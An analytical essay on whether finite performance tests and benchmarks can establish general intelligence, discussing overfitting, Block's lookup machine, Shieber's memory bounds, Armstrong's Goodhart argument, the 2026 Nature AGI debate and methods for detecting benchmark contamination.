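# Can performance tests certify general intelligence? Overfitting and the requirements of a valid test of rationality

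## The argument and the terms it uses

A performance test gives a system a finite set of tasks and scores what it does in them. School exams, IQ tests and the benchmarks that AI developers publish with each new model all work this way. People usually use the score to estimate how the system would do on tasks outside the test. An examiner who sets twenty multiplication problems mainly wants to know whether the student can multiply other numbers too.

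The worry about this inference goes back at least to Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which he contrasts reason, a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, with machines, which would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough of these arrangements to cope with everyday life, but a machine with too few for everyday life might still have enough to pass an exam.

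### A maze agent

Suppose a route-planning program is tested on 100 mazes. Each maze is a five-by-five grid of cells, with the entrance and exit in opposite corners and exactly one route between any two cells. The program is the *agent*: it receives observations (the plan of the maze and its own position) and chooses actions (up, down, left, right). Its *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from its observations so far. The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards, here a maze and a scoring rule that gives 1 point for reaching the exit within 24 moves and 0 otherwise. When the outcome depends on chance, the quantity of interest is the *expected reward*, which is the average reward over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a gate on the route jams one time in ten, an agent that makes no mistakes has an expected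 reward of 0.9.

Write $V(\pi, e)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The test score is the average over the tested mazes:

$$\text{Score}(\pi) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} V(\pi, e_i)$$

The examiner wants a different number. The *target class* is the full set of environments, with their relative frequencies $\mu(e)$, that the test is meant to support a claim about, and the agent's performance on it is

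$$V_\mu(\pi) = \sum_{e} \mu(e)\, V(\pi, e)$$

Suppose the agent solves all 100 mazes. Its code might search each maze's plan for a path to the exit, or it might look up the plan in a table of those 100 mazes and their routes, and stand still if the plan isn't there. Either program would score 100 out of 100. A five-by-five grid allows 557,568,000 different mazes of this kind. If all of them are equally frequent in the target class, the expected reward is 1 for the program that searches and about two in ten million for the one that uses the table.

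Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish the *agent function*, an abstract mapping from the agent's history of perceptions to an action, from the *agent program*, the code that implements the mapping on a particular machine. The planner and the table implement different agent functions, which give the same action for every history the test produces but different actions for almost all others.

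The table is an extreme case of *overfitting*. A system is overfitted when it does better on the tested environments than on untested environments in the target class because someone fitted it to the test or selected it by its test score. A developer who builds a thousand agents and keeps the one with the best score has fitted an agent to the test, even if none of the thousand stores a route.

### What counts as rational

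Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey how AI, economics, philosophy and psychology use the word "rational" and find no unified definition. AI researchers usually define rationality by outcomes, so that a rational agent takes the action with the best expected result given the information it has. Economists mostly use *coherence*, which means consistency among an agent's beliefs and choices, whatever its goals. Philosophers more often examine the reasoning itself, asking whether beliefs are justified and conclusions follow from premises.

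In the mazes, an agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. An agent that always walks to the dead end farthest from the exit scores zero, but it may be entirely coherent if it is pursuing something other than the reward. An agent that deduces each step flawlessly but needs a week to do it reasons soundly, but is useless to anyone who needs a quick answer. The table does not reason about walls at all, yet no agent achieves a better outcome on the 100 test mazes.

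Outcome rationality doesn't require omniscience. An agent that sees only the walls next to it can take a wrong turn and still have chosen the best action given its information. But Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A weaker standard, *calculative rationality*, requires only that the agent eventually arrive at what would have been the right choice when it started deliberating. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

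Their own proposal is *bounded optimality*, which grades programs instead of individual actions. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $E$ the task environment. A bounded-optimal program is the one that does best within those limits:

$$l^{*} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; V(l, M, E)$$

Even by this standard, calling a program "rational" is incomplete without specifying the environments $E$, which complicates testing because the best program depends on them. If $E$ is the 100 test mazes, the processor is slow and speed earns extra points, the table may well be bounded-optimal, since looking up a route is faster than searching for one. If $E$ is all 557,568,000 mazes in the class and memory is modest, a table cannot hold enough routes to do well.

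Some AI authors define intelligence as rationality in this sense. Russell and Subramanian credit Jon Doyle, who in 1983 proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, with "effectively equating" the two. The motive is practical, since a field needs a property that researchers can define precisely, prove that a design has, and have reason to care about when a system shows it in use. On this view, what an agent does matters more than whether it thinks at all.

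Many psychologists distinguish rationality from intelligence. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite Keith Stanovich and colleagues, who consider rationality the broader notion, especially if intelligence means whatever common intelligence tests measure. In their account, rationality includes both the "algorithmic mind", roughly a person's processing ability, and the "reflective mind", the goals and habits of thought that direct it. Someone can have high processing ability and still plan her finances badly. Stanovich therefore proposed a separate set of tests for rational thinking. The psychologist Steven Pinker, however, defines intelligence in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, which is close to the AI authors' position.

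The argument about tests holds either way. It requires only that *general intelligence* mean competence across a wide range of environments, including ones that nobody prepared the agent for. (Some authors formalize this as an average over all computable environments; François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system acquires new skills.) If the AI authors are right, a good test of rationality at least aims at the right property, but if Stanovich is right, we need a second inference, from rationality to intelligence, after the one from the tested environments to the rest.

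### The argument in steps

1. A performance test covers finitely many environments, and the target class contains others.
2. An agent may earn its score through competence across the target class, or because someone fitted it to the tested environments or selected it on them.
3. Both routes can lead to the same score, so the score alone does not reveal which one the agent took.
4. A claim of general competence is a claim about the untested environments as well.
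5. The score therefore supports the general claim only together with a further guarantee that the agent's performance is robust.

*Robust performance* means performance that stays within a stated bound across the target class and a stated range of changes to it.

Guan describes a version of this as the "problem of abstract robustness" in a student thesis from around 2023, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* Guan argues against the idea that a narrow set of test environments, such as an IQ test, could define intelligence. For example, if every question on an arithmetic exam involves multiplying single digits, a pupil can get full marks by repeated addition, which works for 4 × 3 but is impractical for 43 × 24. The examiner includes harder questions so that pupils can't rely on that method.

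Guan explains well why IQ tests can nonetheless be informative about people. The designers pick questions that people answer robustly, so a person who gets a question about opposites right will generally get it right again after a slight rewording. The test relies on this regularity in the population it was made for, and the same regularity can't be assumed in a machine that answers by some other means.

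As evidence, Guan asked ChatGPT four times, with small changes of wording and context, whether *unreal, street, grasp, unwind* and *wrong* are all opposites of words beginning with R. ChatGPT answered yes, no, yes and no. This was a single question to a GPT-3.5 model in the first month after ChatGPT's release, so the result is not evidence about current systems, and the high IQ scores that Guan contrasts with it come from social media and a blog. Guan also concludes too quickly that ChatGPT is unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that a high score on an IQ test cannot justify belief in broad capacities, but they are equally cautious about drawing conclusions from failures. A mistake that no human would make exposes a blind spot, but humans have blind spots too, and nobody takes our susceptibility to optical illusions as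 proof that we lack general intelligence.

Guan's conclusion is more cautious than the example. Guan accepts that machines may well overcome overfitting, and claims only that success on a narrow test cannot amount to intelligence unless something guarantees that the agents who take it perform robustly.

### Robust in which sense

That guarantee is important, but "robust on the test environments" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent gets the same result when the examiner repeats the test, which the table of stored routes does perfectly.

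It can also mean that performance holds up under small changes to the tested tasks. Guan, for example, defines an agent as robust on a task if it does about as well in a neighbourhood of similar tasks. This requirement is stricter, but in the maze example it still falls well short. Each five-by-five maze has 16 internal walls and 24 open passages. Opening one wall and closing one passage gives at most 384 variants per maze, so the 100 test mazes have at most 38,400 such neighbours. An agent that also stored the routes for these neighbours would pass every check of this sort while covering less than 0.01 per cent of the target class.

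The phrase can also mean that the tested environments are *representative*, meaning that the agent's success rate on them matches its success rate on the target class to within a stated margin. Only this last reading supports the general claim, and only for the target class. A result for five-by-five mazes therefore doesn't show how the agent would do on fifty-by-fifty ones unless the guarantee also covers that change in size.

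The weaker checks are still worth running because they can expose unreliable agents. For example, an agent that changes its answer when asked the same question twice cannot be reliable across any class that includes that question. But passing these checks rules out only the crudest forms of fitting.

### Armstrong's version: the examiner must be free to choose

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made much the same point informally in *The flawed Turing test* (2013), ten years before Guan. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Armstrong was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would not be intelligent. His reason was Goodhart's law. Once people use an indicator to make decisions, they have an incentive to optimize the indicator itself, and it stops tracking what it used to track.

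Armstrong imagined a school inspector who questions a group of 14-year-olds and finds them superb on the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The pupils' answers are still good, but they are no longer much evidence of an all-round education. Similarly, if a machine built to track rats across a city passed a Turing test, Armstrong would have counted that as strong evidence of intelligence. He would have given less weight to the same transcript from a machine designed to pass.

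One commenter thought this undersold Turing's test, in which the judge may ask anything and the standard is set by the human on the other line, not by a pass mark. The number of answers to prepare also grows quickly. If the judge's third question asks the machine to compare the first two, a stock of canned answers has to cover pairs of questions instead of single ones. Armstrong replied by proposing to leave the agreed format altogether, for example by extending the deadline or demanding a video. He explained why in his follow-up, *General intelligence test* (2013). The space of conversations looks too large to prepare for, but people produce millions of examples of conversation every hour, and reasonably clever algorithms trained on them might do well enough. The examiner should therefore be free to pick any real-world problem without announcing it beforehand. He proposed to call a system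 generally intelligent if it "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment".

The bet is still hard to settle. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes some people who believe that language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, others who agree that the models have passed but deny that passing shows intelligence, and others who deny that the models have passed.

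Commenters objected that humans would fail Armstrong's test too, and questioned the use of a definition of intelligence that nothing satisfies. One suggested that a person would behave stupidly in a world where whatever has happened before becomes *less* likely to happen again. Others pointed out that most mathematicians can't compose music and that plenty of people can't find a typo in a web page's code.

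Armstrong conceded the facts but replied that generality is a matter of degree. He argued that no algorithm does well in every environment, so systems differ in how far their competence extends. Elsewhere in the discussion he set a stricter requirement, that a machine should not be extremely stupid in any area where humans have minimal competence. Later, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he called humans "very far from being general intelligences" because we would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine (an abstract computer) picked at random.

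This reply seems right, but if generality comes in degrees, calling an agent "generally intelligent" is not very informative until someone specifies which environments count and how much each one counts. Armstrong's tightened requirement begins to specify a target class with "areas where humans have minimal competence", but letting an examiner choose any task doesn't complete the specification. That freedom is valuable because it makes preparation hard, but an examiner who picks one surprising task learns only how the agent does on that task. Examiners also pick tasks that occur to them, often ones they expect to be difficult, so their choices aren't a random sample of any class of tasks.

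### Certification and evidence

Armstrong's rat-tracker also shows a limit of the numbered argument. The argument concludes that a score cannot *establish* general competence without a guarantee, but it doesn't follow that the score is worthless.

Suppose an examiner initially thinks the maze agent is as likely to be able to plan as not. An agent that can plan will certainly solve all 100 mazes. If the mazes were public and the agent's developers ambitious, an agent that can't plan might also have, say, a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score. A perfect score would then move the odds that the agent can plan only from 1:1 to 10:9. If the mazes were secret and the developers had built the agent to sort mail, the chance of a perfect score without planning might be 1 per cent, and the same result would move the odds to 100:1. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Armstrong's. How strongly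 a score supports competence depends on how easily an incompetent system could have obtained it, which can't be determined from the score alone.

Odds of 100:1 are strong evidence, but they fall short of *certification*, which is a claim about the target class with a stated error bound and stated assumptions. A certificate for the maze agent would name the class (five-by-five mazes, all equally frequent), the largest share of them on which the agent may fail, and the probability that the certifying procedure has gone wrong. It would also state the assumptions behind these figures, such as that the examiner drew the test mazes at random from the class and that no one used them to build or select the agent. If the developers had a copy of the mazes, the second assumption is false and the certificate is void regardless of the agent's score.

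## Why passing a finite test leaves other explanations open

### Building a second agent that passes

The table of stored routes might look like a trick that works only for mazes, but anyone who knows a finite test in advance can build a similar agent for it. Let the test consist of environments $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each of which ends after a limited number of steps, and let $\pi$ be an agent that passes. A *history* is everything the agent has observed and done up to a given moment. Let $H_T$ be the set of histories that can arise when $\pi$ takes the test, and define a second agent:

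$$\pi'(h) = \begin{cases} \pi(h) & \text{if } h \in H_T \\ \text{stand still} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the start of a test environment, $\pi'$ receives an observation that $\pi$ could also have received. The history is therefore in $H_T$, and $\pi'$ acts as $\pi$ would. The environment's response depends only on the history so far, so after the same history, the next observation has the same probabilities for both agents. The resulting history is also in $H_T$, so the agents continue to act alike until the test ends. Therefore $V(\pi', e_i) = V(\pi, e_i)$ for every tested environment, and the two agents have the same expected score.

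For the maze planner, the construction gives an agent $\pi'$ that behaves like the table of stored routes. This agent would be harder to expose if the agents saw only the walls next to them instead of the whole maze, because an untested maze can look like a tested one for several moves. Until the first unfamiliar junction, $\pi'$ would move sensibly.

General competence can't be deduced from a perfect score, because $\pi'$ has a perfect score and almost no competence. A longer test doesn't help, because success on the tested mazes still wouldn't guarantee success on untested ones.

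The score can still be evidence despite this construction. An agent either solves or fails each of the 557,567,900 untested mazes, so $2^{557{,}567{,}900}$ patterns of success and failure fit a perfect score. An examiner has no reason to think these patterns equally likely, because agents aren't produced at random. To build $\pi'$, for example, someone has to know which 100 mazes are on the test. If the examiner did think the patterns equally likely, then after 100 successes she would still give the agent a 50 per cent chance of solving maze 101. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a general version of this point.)

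It therefore matters whether the examiner chooses the test before or after the developers hand over the agent. For every test there is an agent that passes it and fails nearly everywhere else, but this doesn't mean that a single incompetent agent can pass every test. Suppose the developers hand over an agent that can solve only 100 mazes, and the examiner then draws 100 at random from the full class. The agent's chance of a perfect score is about 1 in $10^{675}$.

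### Block's lookup machine

A single new maze will usually expose $\pi'$. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that no new question could expose within an hour. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This view demands more than passing one Turing test, because it also covers remarks the judge could have made but didn't.

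Block's machine is possible because a person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. A very large and well-funded team goes through all of them and keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks a stored conversation at random from those that begin with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. A version that needs less storage uses a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

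The machine responds sensibly to everything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right replies, retrieving what other people thought up beforehand, isn't intelligent. He would still count Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films as intelligent, even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

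Block's machine poses a different problem from $\pi'$. The score of $\pi'$ is unrepresentative, whereas Block's machine does equally well on tested and untested conversations of up to an hour. Anyone who defines intelligence by outcomes has to admit that the machine is fully competent within that class and can object only that the class is narrow, while those who care about the reasoning behind the replies will say that the machine has none. More conversations of the same length can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what the machine would say.

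One objection to Block's argument was that the builders need to know the length of the test. Block replied that people have a limit too, since no human could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. He can defend his point about the concept of intelligence this way, but an examiner can still use the builders' limit. If she keeps the length of the test secret, they have to prepare for the longest conversation she might hold.

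### Shieber's reply: the table would not fit

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber considers Block's argument the strongest against the Turing test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) concedes that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he replies that the machine relies on memorization and needs memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He therefore adds the condition that the agent must be able to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage exponential in the sequence's length. Block's machine is not a counterexample to this amended criterion. Shieber doesn't claim to have shown that the criterion is right, since some other argument might still defeat it.

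A small case shows how the table grows. In a game of Twenty Questions, the judge thinks of an object, the machine prints twenty questions one after another, the judge answers yes or no to each, and the machine names the object. A pure lookup machine needs one line for every possible sequence of answers:

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

A phone could hold a million lines. But each extra question doubles the table, so forty questions would need about a trillion. In general, if the judge can choose among $b$ remarks at each of $m$ turns, the table needs $b^m$ lines, and in ordinary conversation $b$ is very large.

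Block himself estimated how many strings a full hour of conversation allows. He assumed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he calls arbitrary) and that the participants type about a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings. If the judge types half of the sentences and the machine stores a tree with one reply to each remark, the number of branches depends only on the judge's fifty sentences, but it is still $10^{750}$.

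Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked in the other direction, from the size of a memory to the longest conversation it could cover. He assumed that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, and that people speak about 200 words a minute. Conversation then carries 1,000 bits a minute, and a memory of $N$ bits runs out after

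$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{1000} \text{ minutes}$$

The logarithm makes extra storage almost useless. In most of his cases, Shieber assumes that matter can store one bit per Planck volume, a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across. He describes this as a gross overestimate.

| Memory | Bits | Conversation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere of one mile radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 5.6 seconds |
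| Same sphere, one bit per Planck volume | 7 × 10<sup>115</sup> | 23 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 4 × 10<sup>126</sup> | 25 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> | 37 seconds |

Even the last figure is too high, because a signal from the far side of such a memory would take billions of years to arrive. If the signal must arrive before the conversation ends, as Shieber requires, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. An hour of conversation at the same rate carries 60,000 bits and would need a table of about $10^{18{,}000}$ entries.

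Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible counterexample was enough. He imagined a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a human head. An examiner has a more practical task, which is to decide which explanations of a pass to take seriously. Shieber's figures let her dismiss pure lookup without any theory of what intelligence is.

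Correct answers count against other explanations only if the judge can ask anything. Shieber compares the Turing test to an *interactive proof*, a computer science procedure in which a verifier asks a prover unpredictable questions. In his example, the prover claims to know that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles it and asks which one it was. If the networks actually have the same structure, the prover can only guess, so the chance of getting through $k$ rounds by luck is 1 in $2^k$. A recording of earlier rounds doesn't help, because the verifier makes a fresh choice each time.

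Shieber applies the same idea to a general capacity, with the examiner drawing questions at random from all possible ones. By his calculation, an agent that can answer at most half of all possible questions has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of correctly answering more than three-quarters of 100 randomly drawn questions. A fixed exam with 500 published questions lacks these protections, because an agent can pass it by looking up the answers in a 500-line table.

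### Partial memory and shortcuts

Shieber's argument rules out a machine that has only a table. Block had already suggested a more modest design for a machine that only has to do as well as most people, who misread things, get bored and ramble. The machine would combine a relatively small number of stored conversation trees with a "bag of tricks" like the one Joseph Weizenbaum used in the 1960s.

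Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist by searching each remark for keywords. A sentence about someone's father would produce a reply such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If the program found no keyword, it returned to something the user had said earlier or used a stock phrase. These tricks took about 200 lines of code and almost no memory, and they worked on much of what people typed. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. It usually failed, though, when people set out to probe it.

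The mazes have a shortcut of this kind too. An agent can walk with its left hand on the wall, without looking at the plan. Each maze has 24 passages and no loops, so a full tour along the walls uses each passage twice and takes 48 moves. A left-handed walker and a right-handed one make the same tour in opposite directions, so at least one of them reaches the exit within the time limit of 24 moves. Every maze also has an equally frequent mirror image in the class, with left and right swapped. The left-hand rule therefore solves at least half of all the mazes without any planning.

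An agent that stores a table of routes for the 100 published mazes and uses the left-hand rule on all others gets a perfect score on the test and at least 50 per cent on the target class. It needs little memory, so Shieber's limit doesn't rule it out, and unlike $\pi'$ it doesn't freeze on a new maze. A few extra mazes might not expose it, but 100 fresh ones from the full class almost certainly would.

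Fresh mazes don't help if they come from a skewed source. Suppose the examiner generates her mazes with a program that happens to favour layouts in which the left-hand rule is quick. The rule might then solve 95 per cent of the published mazes and 95 per cent of any secret ones from the same program, without storing any routes. Secrecy defeats the table, which requires knowing the particular mazes, but not a shortcut that relies only on a regularity in how the examiner makes them. If the rule solved 95 per cent of the *target class*, the score would be accurate. One could still object, with Block, that the agent doesn't plan, but not that the test had overstated its ability.

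Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, conclude from cases like these that a claim of intelligence has meaning only relative to a stated evaluator. They borrow the idea from the theory of randomness, where a sequence is "random enough" for a particular observer if that observer can't tell it from the real thing. A coin toss is fair between two friends, but not if one of them has sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Let $g$ be the system under test, $\mu$ the genuine capability and $e$ an evaluator that questions one of them and accepts or rejects it. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, to within a margin $\varepsilon$, if

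$$\big|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

A system can too easily pass an evaluator that draws questions from a fixed dataset, because it can learn shortcuts that produce the right answers to those questions. Murty and colleagues recommend that developers who spend more on a model also spend more on its evaluation. Their definition is useful mainly because it makes people state how thorough the test was, but it doesn't specify which evaluator would be thorough enough for a claim of *general* intelligence.

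### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the core of their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They take general intelligence to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues ask that we treat machines the same way.

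Chen and colleagues rely on a range of evidence instead of one decisive test. In her summary of their article, Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three levels of evidence. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the leading language models have reached the lower two levels and that few humans reach the third.

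*Nature* then published a short response by three critics. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on benchmarks does not guarantee it. Developers increasingly train systems on benchmarks or closely similar material, and very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one of their examples, from Loru and colleagues (2025), language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

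The critics are right that benchmark success doesn't entail general intelligence, as $\pi'$ shows. But Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates, so the disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. The critics go too far when they say that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support reliable generalization. Their own example contradicts this, because a difference in behaviour, the models' confidence in doubtful cases, revealed the different criteria. The estimates they cite of how much of a typical job AI can do reliably are also weak evidence here, because they date from 2023 and don't describe the systems of 2026.

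*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) makes a similar argument in terms of logic. General ability would produce a high score, but other methods could too, so inferring general ability from the score affirms the consequent. This argument is correct about deduction, but it would also rule out a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease, which nobody expects to be deductively valid.

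### Does the comparison with people hold?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, accepts that we judge other people by their behaviour but says we also use other information. We know that they are human and, in an exam, that they have no phone. He says a quick look is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Asking more of a machine for these reasons isn't prejudice, because it just uses all the available information.

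Maudlin also appeals to the lookup table, and he dismisses its impossible size by saying that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller. That begs the question, because Chen and colleagues dispute that language models are unintelligent. His point about background information doesn't depend on this argument.

Preparation is the most important part of that background. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, by 115 points. Language models have had access to far more practice material and past papers than anyone could memorize in 20 hours. Armstrong's school inspector discounted the pupils' answers for the same reason. Block gives the more extreme example of a man with a photographic memory and little understanding who recites one side of a brilliant philosophical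 conversation that others wrote for him. Few people could do this, so we rarely worry about it with them.

Chen and colleagues address the difference in training by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true, and if the claim were only that a model is good at chess, its training wouldn't matter. But the two masters' records support different predictions about a game that neither has played. The one who needed a year has shown that she learns quickly, while the other may need another ten. A claim of general intelligence includes such predictions, so the amount of preparation matters even when the resulting skill is the same.

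Several passes are stronger evidence when the outcomes are independent. Suppose a system without general ability, but with a lot of relevant training material, has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten exams. If the outcomes are independent, it passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes are strong evidence of something more. But if the training material covers either all ten exams or none of them, the system passes all ten half the time, and the last nine passes add nothing to the first. Chen and colleagues' argument from many kinds of evidence is therefore strongest where a single explanation, such as exposure to past papers, can't account for all of them.

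In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that exposure can rarely be ruled out for public benchmarks, and that this weakens the inference from score to capability. They also believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. That claim is much more contested, but the argument about exposure doesn't depend on it.

Success on new problems is harder to attribute to memorized answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge reports that language models have correctly proved some open problems in mathematics, which no answer key could have contained. They attribute these results to rapid search and recombination of known techniques. That may be accurate, but search and recombination are different from lookup, and much of human mathematics fits the same description. Whether the ability is narrow depends on how the system does on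 other new problems, including ones that call for different techniques.

So the comparison with people holds in part. *Talking about Large Language Models* warns against unreflectingly applying the intuitions we use with one another to systems that work so differently, but Block's Martians illustrate that working differently isn't itself a reason to deny intelligence. We can take much for granted about a stranger after a short conversation because we have long experience of how one human ability goes with another. We lack that experience with machines, though further behavioural tests could supply some of it. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, most benchmark studies report only accuracy, and they rarely repeat or reword the questions or check whether a system does equally well on other tests of the same ability.

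## How AI systems come to score above their general ability

A published benchmark score can differ from what the system would do across the target class for two reasons. The marking may be wrong, so that the system gets credit for tasks it didn't solve or loses credit for tasks it did. Or the marking may be right, but the system does unusually well on the tested tasks. Let $S$ be the published score, $S^{*}$ the score that correct marking would have given, and $V_\mu$ performance on the target class. Then

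$$S - V_\mu = (S - S^{*}) + (S^{*} - V_\mu)$$

Flawed scoring affects the first bracket, which can be negative. Overfitting, luck and unrepresentative tasks affect the second. Suppose an agent scores 90 out of 100 on a maze test, but reached five of the exits through a hole in a simulated wall that the examiner had overlooked. It would solve only 60 per cent of the full class of mazes. Its score is therefore 30 points too high, 5 because of the marking and 25 because the test mazes suited it. If the developers then improve the planner so that the agent solves 80 per cent of the class, its general ability has risen, whatever happens to its score.

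### Test items in the training data

The most familiar cause is *contamination*, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists three sources of contamination: web pages that quote benchmark questions, synthetic data that developers build from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions.

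Developers can search their own training data for text that overlaps with benchmark questions. The K2-Horizon team looked for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in a benchmark question, gave rare runs more weight, and removed the documents that matched. They found little contamination, but this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) extends the idea to a model that was not trained on the question itself but was trained on enough related material to point it to the answer. That definition seems too broad, because a student who has read the textbook has also seen related material. The important question is whether the material also helps with the untested part of the target class.

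An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on the test questions can raise a model's score. It compares three versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six benchmarks. The first version trained on 15,000 clean examples, meaning ones not taken from the benchmarks, and averaged 42.5 per cent. The second trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3 per cent. The third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2 per cent. On one of the benchmarks, Minerva Math, the second version beat the third by 44.5 to 37.5 per cent.

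Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for signs in its output that it has seen the test questions. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some hidden options correctly on the new problems, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

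Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, recommend a different method, by Oren and colleagues, for proving that a model has trained on test questions. If the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, it has almost certainly trained on the published file. However, Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

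### Rewriting the questions

An examiner can also check for memorization by changing the test. If a model has memorized a question's answer, its accuracy should fall when the examiner rewords the question or replaces it with a new, equally hard one. GSM1k, an early example from 2024, consisted of new school arithmetic problems in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent for some model families and hardly at all for others.

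Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, changed the facts in a set of articles while keeping the reasoning needed to answer questions about them. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. For every article, they made ten fictitious versions with invented people, places, companies, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article gave the numbers of injured and dead in an accident, the replacements still had to add up to the total number of casualties. The model always received the article with the questions, so it could answer them by reading and reasoning, whether the article was original or fictitious.

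All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when the correct answer depended on the replaced facts. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most were smaller open models. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required inference beyond arithmetic or dates. When the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the real article, so they weren't simply reciting facts. Familiar subject matter seems to help their reasoning in some other way.

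Nobody fitted the models to these questions, so this isn't overfitting in the strict sense. But a test of famous topics will overstate how well a model handles a company's internal documents, which it has never seen.

Opoku and Banahene stayed closer to the original questions. They sampled 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and obtained two new wordings of each that preserved the numbers and the answer. They tested five open models, none larger than about seven billion parameters, on every version. No model did clearly better on the published wording. The differences ranged from 2.5 points higher on the new wordings to 4.5 points higher on the published one.

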